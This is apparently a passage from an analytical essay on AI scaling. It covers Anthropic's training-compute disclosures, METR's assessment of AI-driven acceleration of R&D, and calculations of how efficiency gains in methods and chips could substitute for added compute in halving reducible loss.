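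Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that compute is still an important basis for AI research.

The disclosure doesn't give a rate of progress, because Anthropic hasn't published the compute for each model. It also covers only "most" models. Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The count also presumably leaves out the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to train so efficiently. A developer that uses less compute for the final run and more for research has shifted compute from one use to another.

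For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The assessment found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Compute may still have been growing at its old rate, so this finding applies only to the speedup, not to all of Anthropic's progress.

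METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It sees no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it says its view of the bottlenecks has changed several times. If METR is right, Anthropic at least is not running low on ideas, because AI systems are helping to find them faster.

The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The tasks mostly have clear answers, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check whether METR has a stronger case than it could publish, though it might.

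### Adding up the gains

Halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute, and a developer could get part of that from one-off gains in precision and software. Going from 16 bits to 4 would at best make arithmetic four times as fast on a GB200, and raising utilization from about 20% to about 40% would double the speed again. Together, these gains would provide at most a factor of 8, which is about half of the 49-fold increase on a logarithmic scale and leaves a factor of about 6.1 still to be found.

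That estimate of the one-off gains is generous, because it assumes that the 4-bit model is just as accurate, that every operation speeds up equally and that utilization stays high on a faster chip. Many developers already train in 8 bits, so lower precision can give them at most another factor of 2 on that chip. Their combined gain would be 4, which on a log scale is a little over a third of the way to the factor of 49 needed for the first halving. The second halving takes another factor of 49, and these two sources would have nothing left to contribute to it.

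Steady yearly efficiency gains can eventually replace the added compute needed for both halvings. The table shows how long a developer with a constant budget would need to gain the equivalent of 49 times the compute. The last column also accounts for Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year.

| Assumed gain from better methods | Years from methods alone | Years with better chips as well |
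|---|---|---|
| None | never | 9.8 |
| 1.9-fold a year (Patel and Han, if their two factors multiply) | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.1-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023) | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 6-fold a year (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Multiplying the gains from chips and methods is reasonable here, because better chips lower the price of each operation and better methods reduce the number of operations needed. Using the same rate every year is more doubtful, because most of Gundlach's 2.1-fold rate came from changes whose benefit grew with training budgets. A developer whose compute stayed the same would not have gained that much.

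The sixfold rate is also based on benchmark scores and includes gains from reinforcement learning, which don't show up in pretraining loss. After two years at that rate, a developer might have a model as capable as one trained with 49 times the compute, and just as useful to most users, even though its reducible loss might not have halved.

### Repeated doublings or a shrinking supply of ideas

Lu argues that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. He separates the computation that a scaling law calls for from the chips, time and electricity needed to perform it. For a developer with a constant yearly budget of these resources, the share of the reducible loss that remains after t years is

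X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)

Here β is the number of efficiency doublings per year and κ is the exponent for compute. The bracket adds up all the compute the developer has accumulated, starting with one year's worth. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the formula gives these times:

| Growth in efficiency | Time to the first halving | Further time to the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 years | about 2,300 years |
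| Doubling every two years | 8 years | 11 years |
| Sixfold a year | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |

Without efficiency gains, diminishing returns soon halt progress. If efficiency doubles regularly, each halving of the reducible loss eventually takes as long as the one before. Lu compares this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. He sees Moore's law as an expectation around which an industry organized its work, rather than a law of nature.

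Dettmers could accept all of this and still expect scaling to end, because Lu's formula shows that the doublings are necessary but doesn't show that anyone will find them.

Small gains can add up to a factor of 49. Kimi Linear had a 1.16-fold advantage over full attention. Reaching 49 would take about 26 gains of that size if they multiplied fully, or about 39 if they overlapped as much as the improvements in the MIT experiments did. A sixfold yearly rate would take 12 such gains a year, or one a month, before allowing for overlap. That doesn't sound impossible for a large laboratory with AI systems running many of its experiments.

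The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows the process on a small scale. Contestants compete to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100s. The time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to less than 3 by early 2025, over about 20 records, or very roughly 15% per record. Each record built on the one before, so the total already accounts for overlap between the improvements. But the contest measures elapsed time, and part of the gain came from faster kernels. A trick that helps such a small model also may not help one thousands of times larger.

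Many small efficiency gains can together match a breakthrough for a while, and between 2023 and 2026 they probably provided much of the improvement that a breakthrough would have, along with the larger gain from reinforcement learning. But after 26 gains of 1.16-fold, a developer needs 26 more for the next halving, whereas a breakthrough that improves the exponent reduces the compute needed for every later halving without further ideas. A developer without such a breakthrough has to keep funding research, and much of that money goes to compute for experiments. If budgets stopped growing, the small gains would probably become rarer too, unless AI systems learned to find them with fewer experiments.
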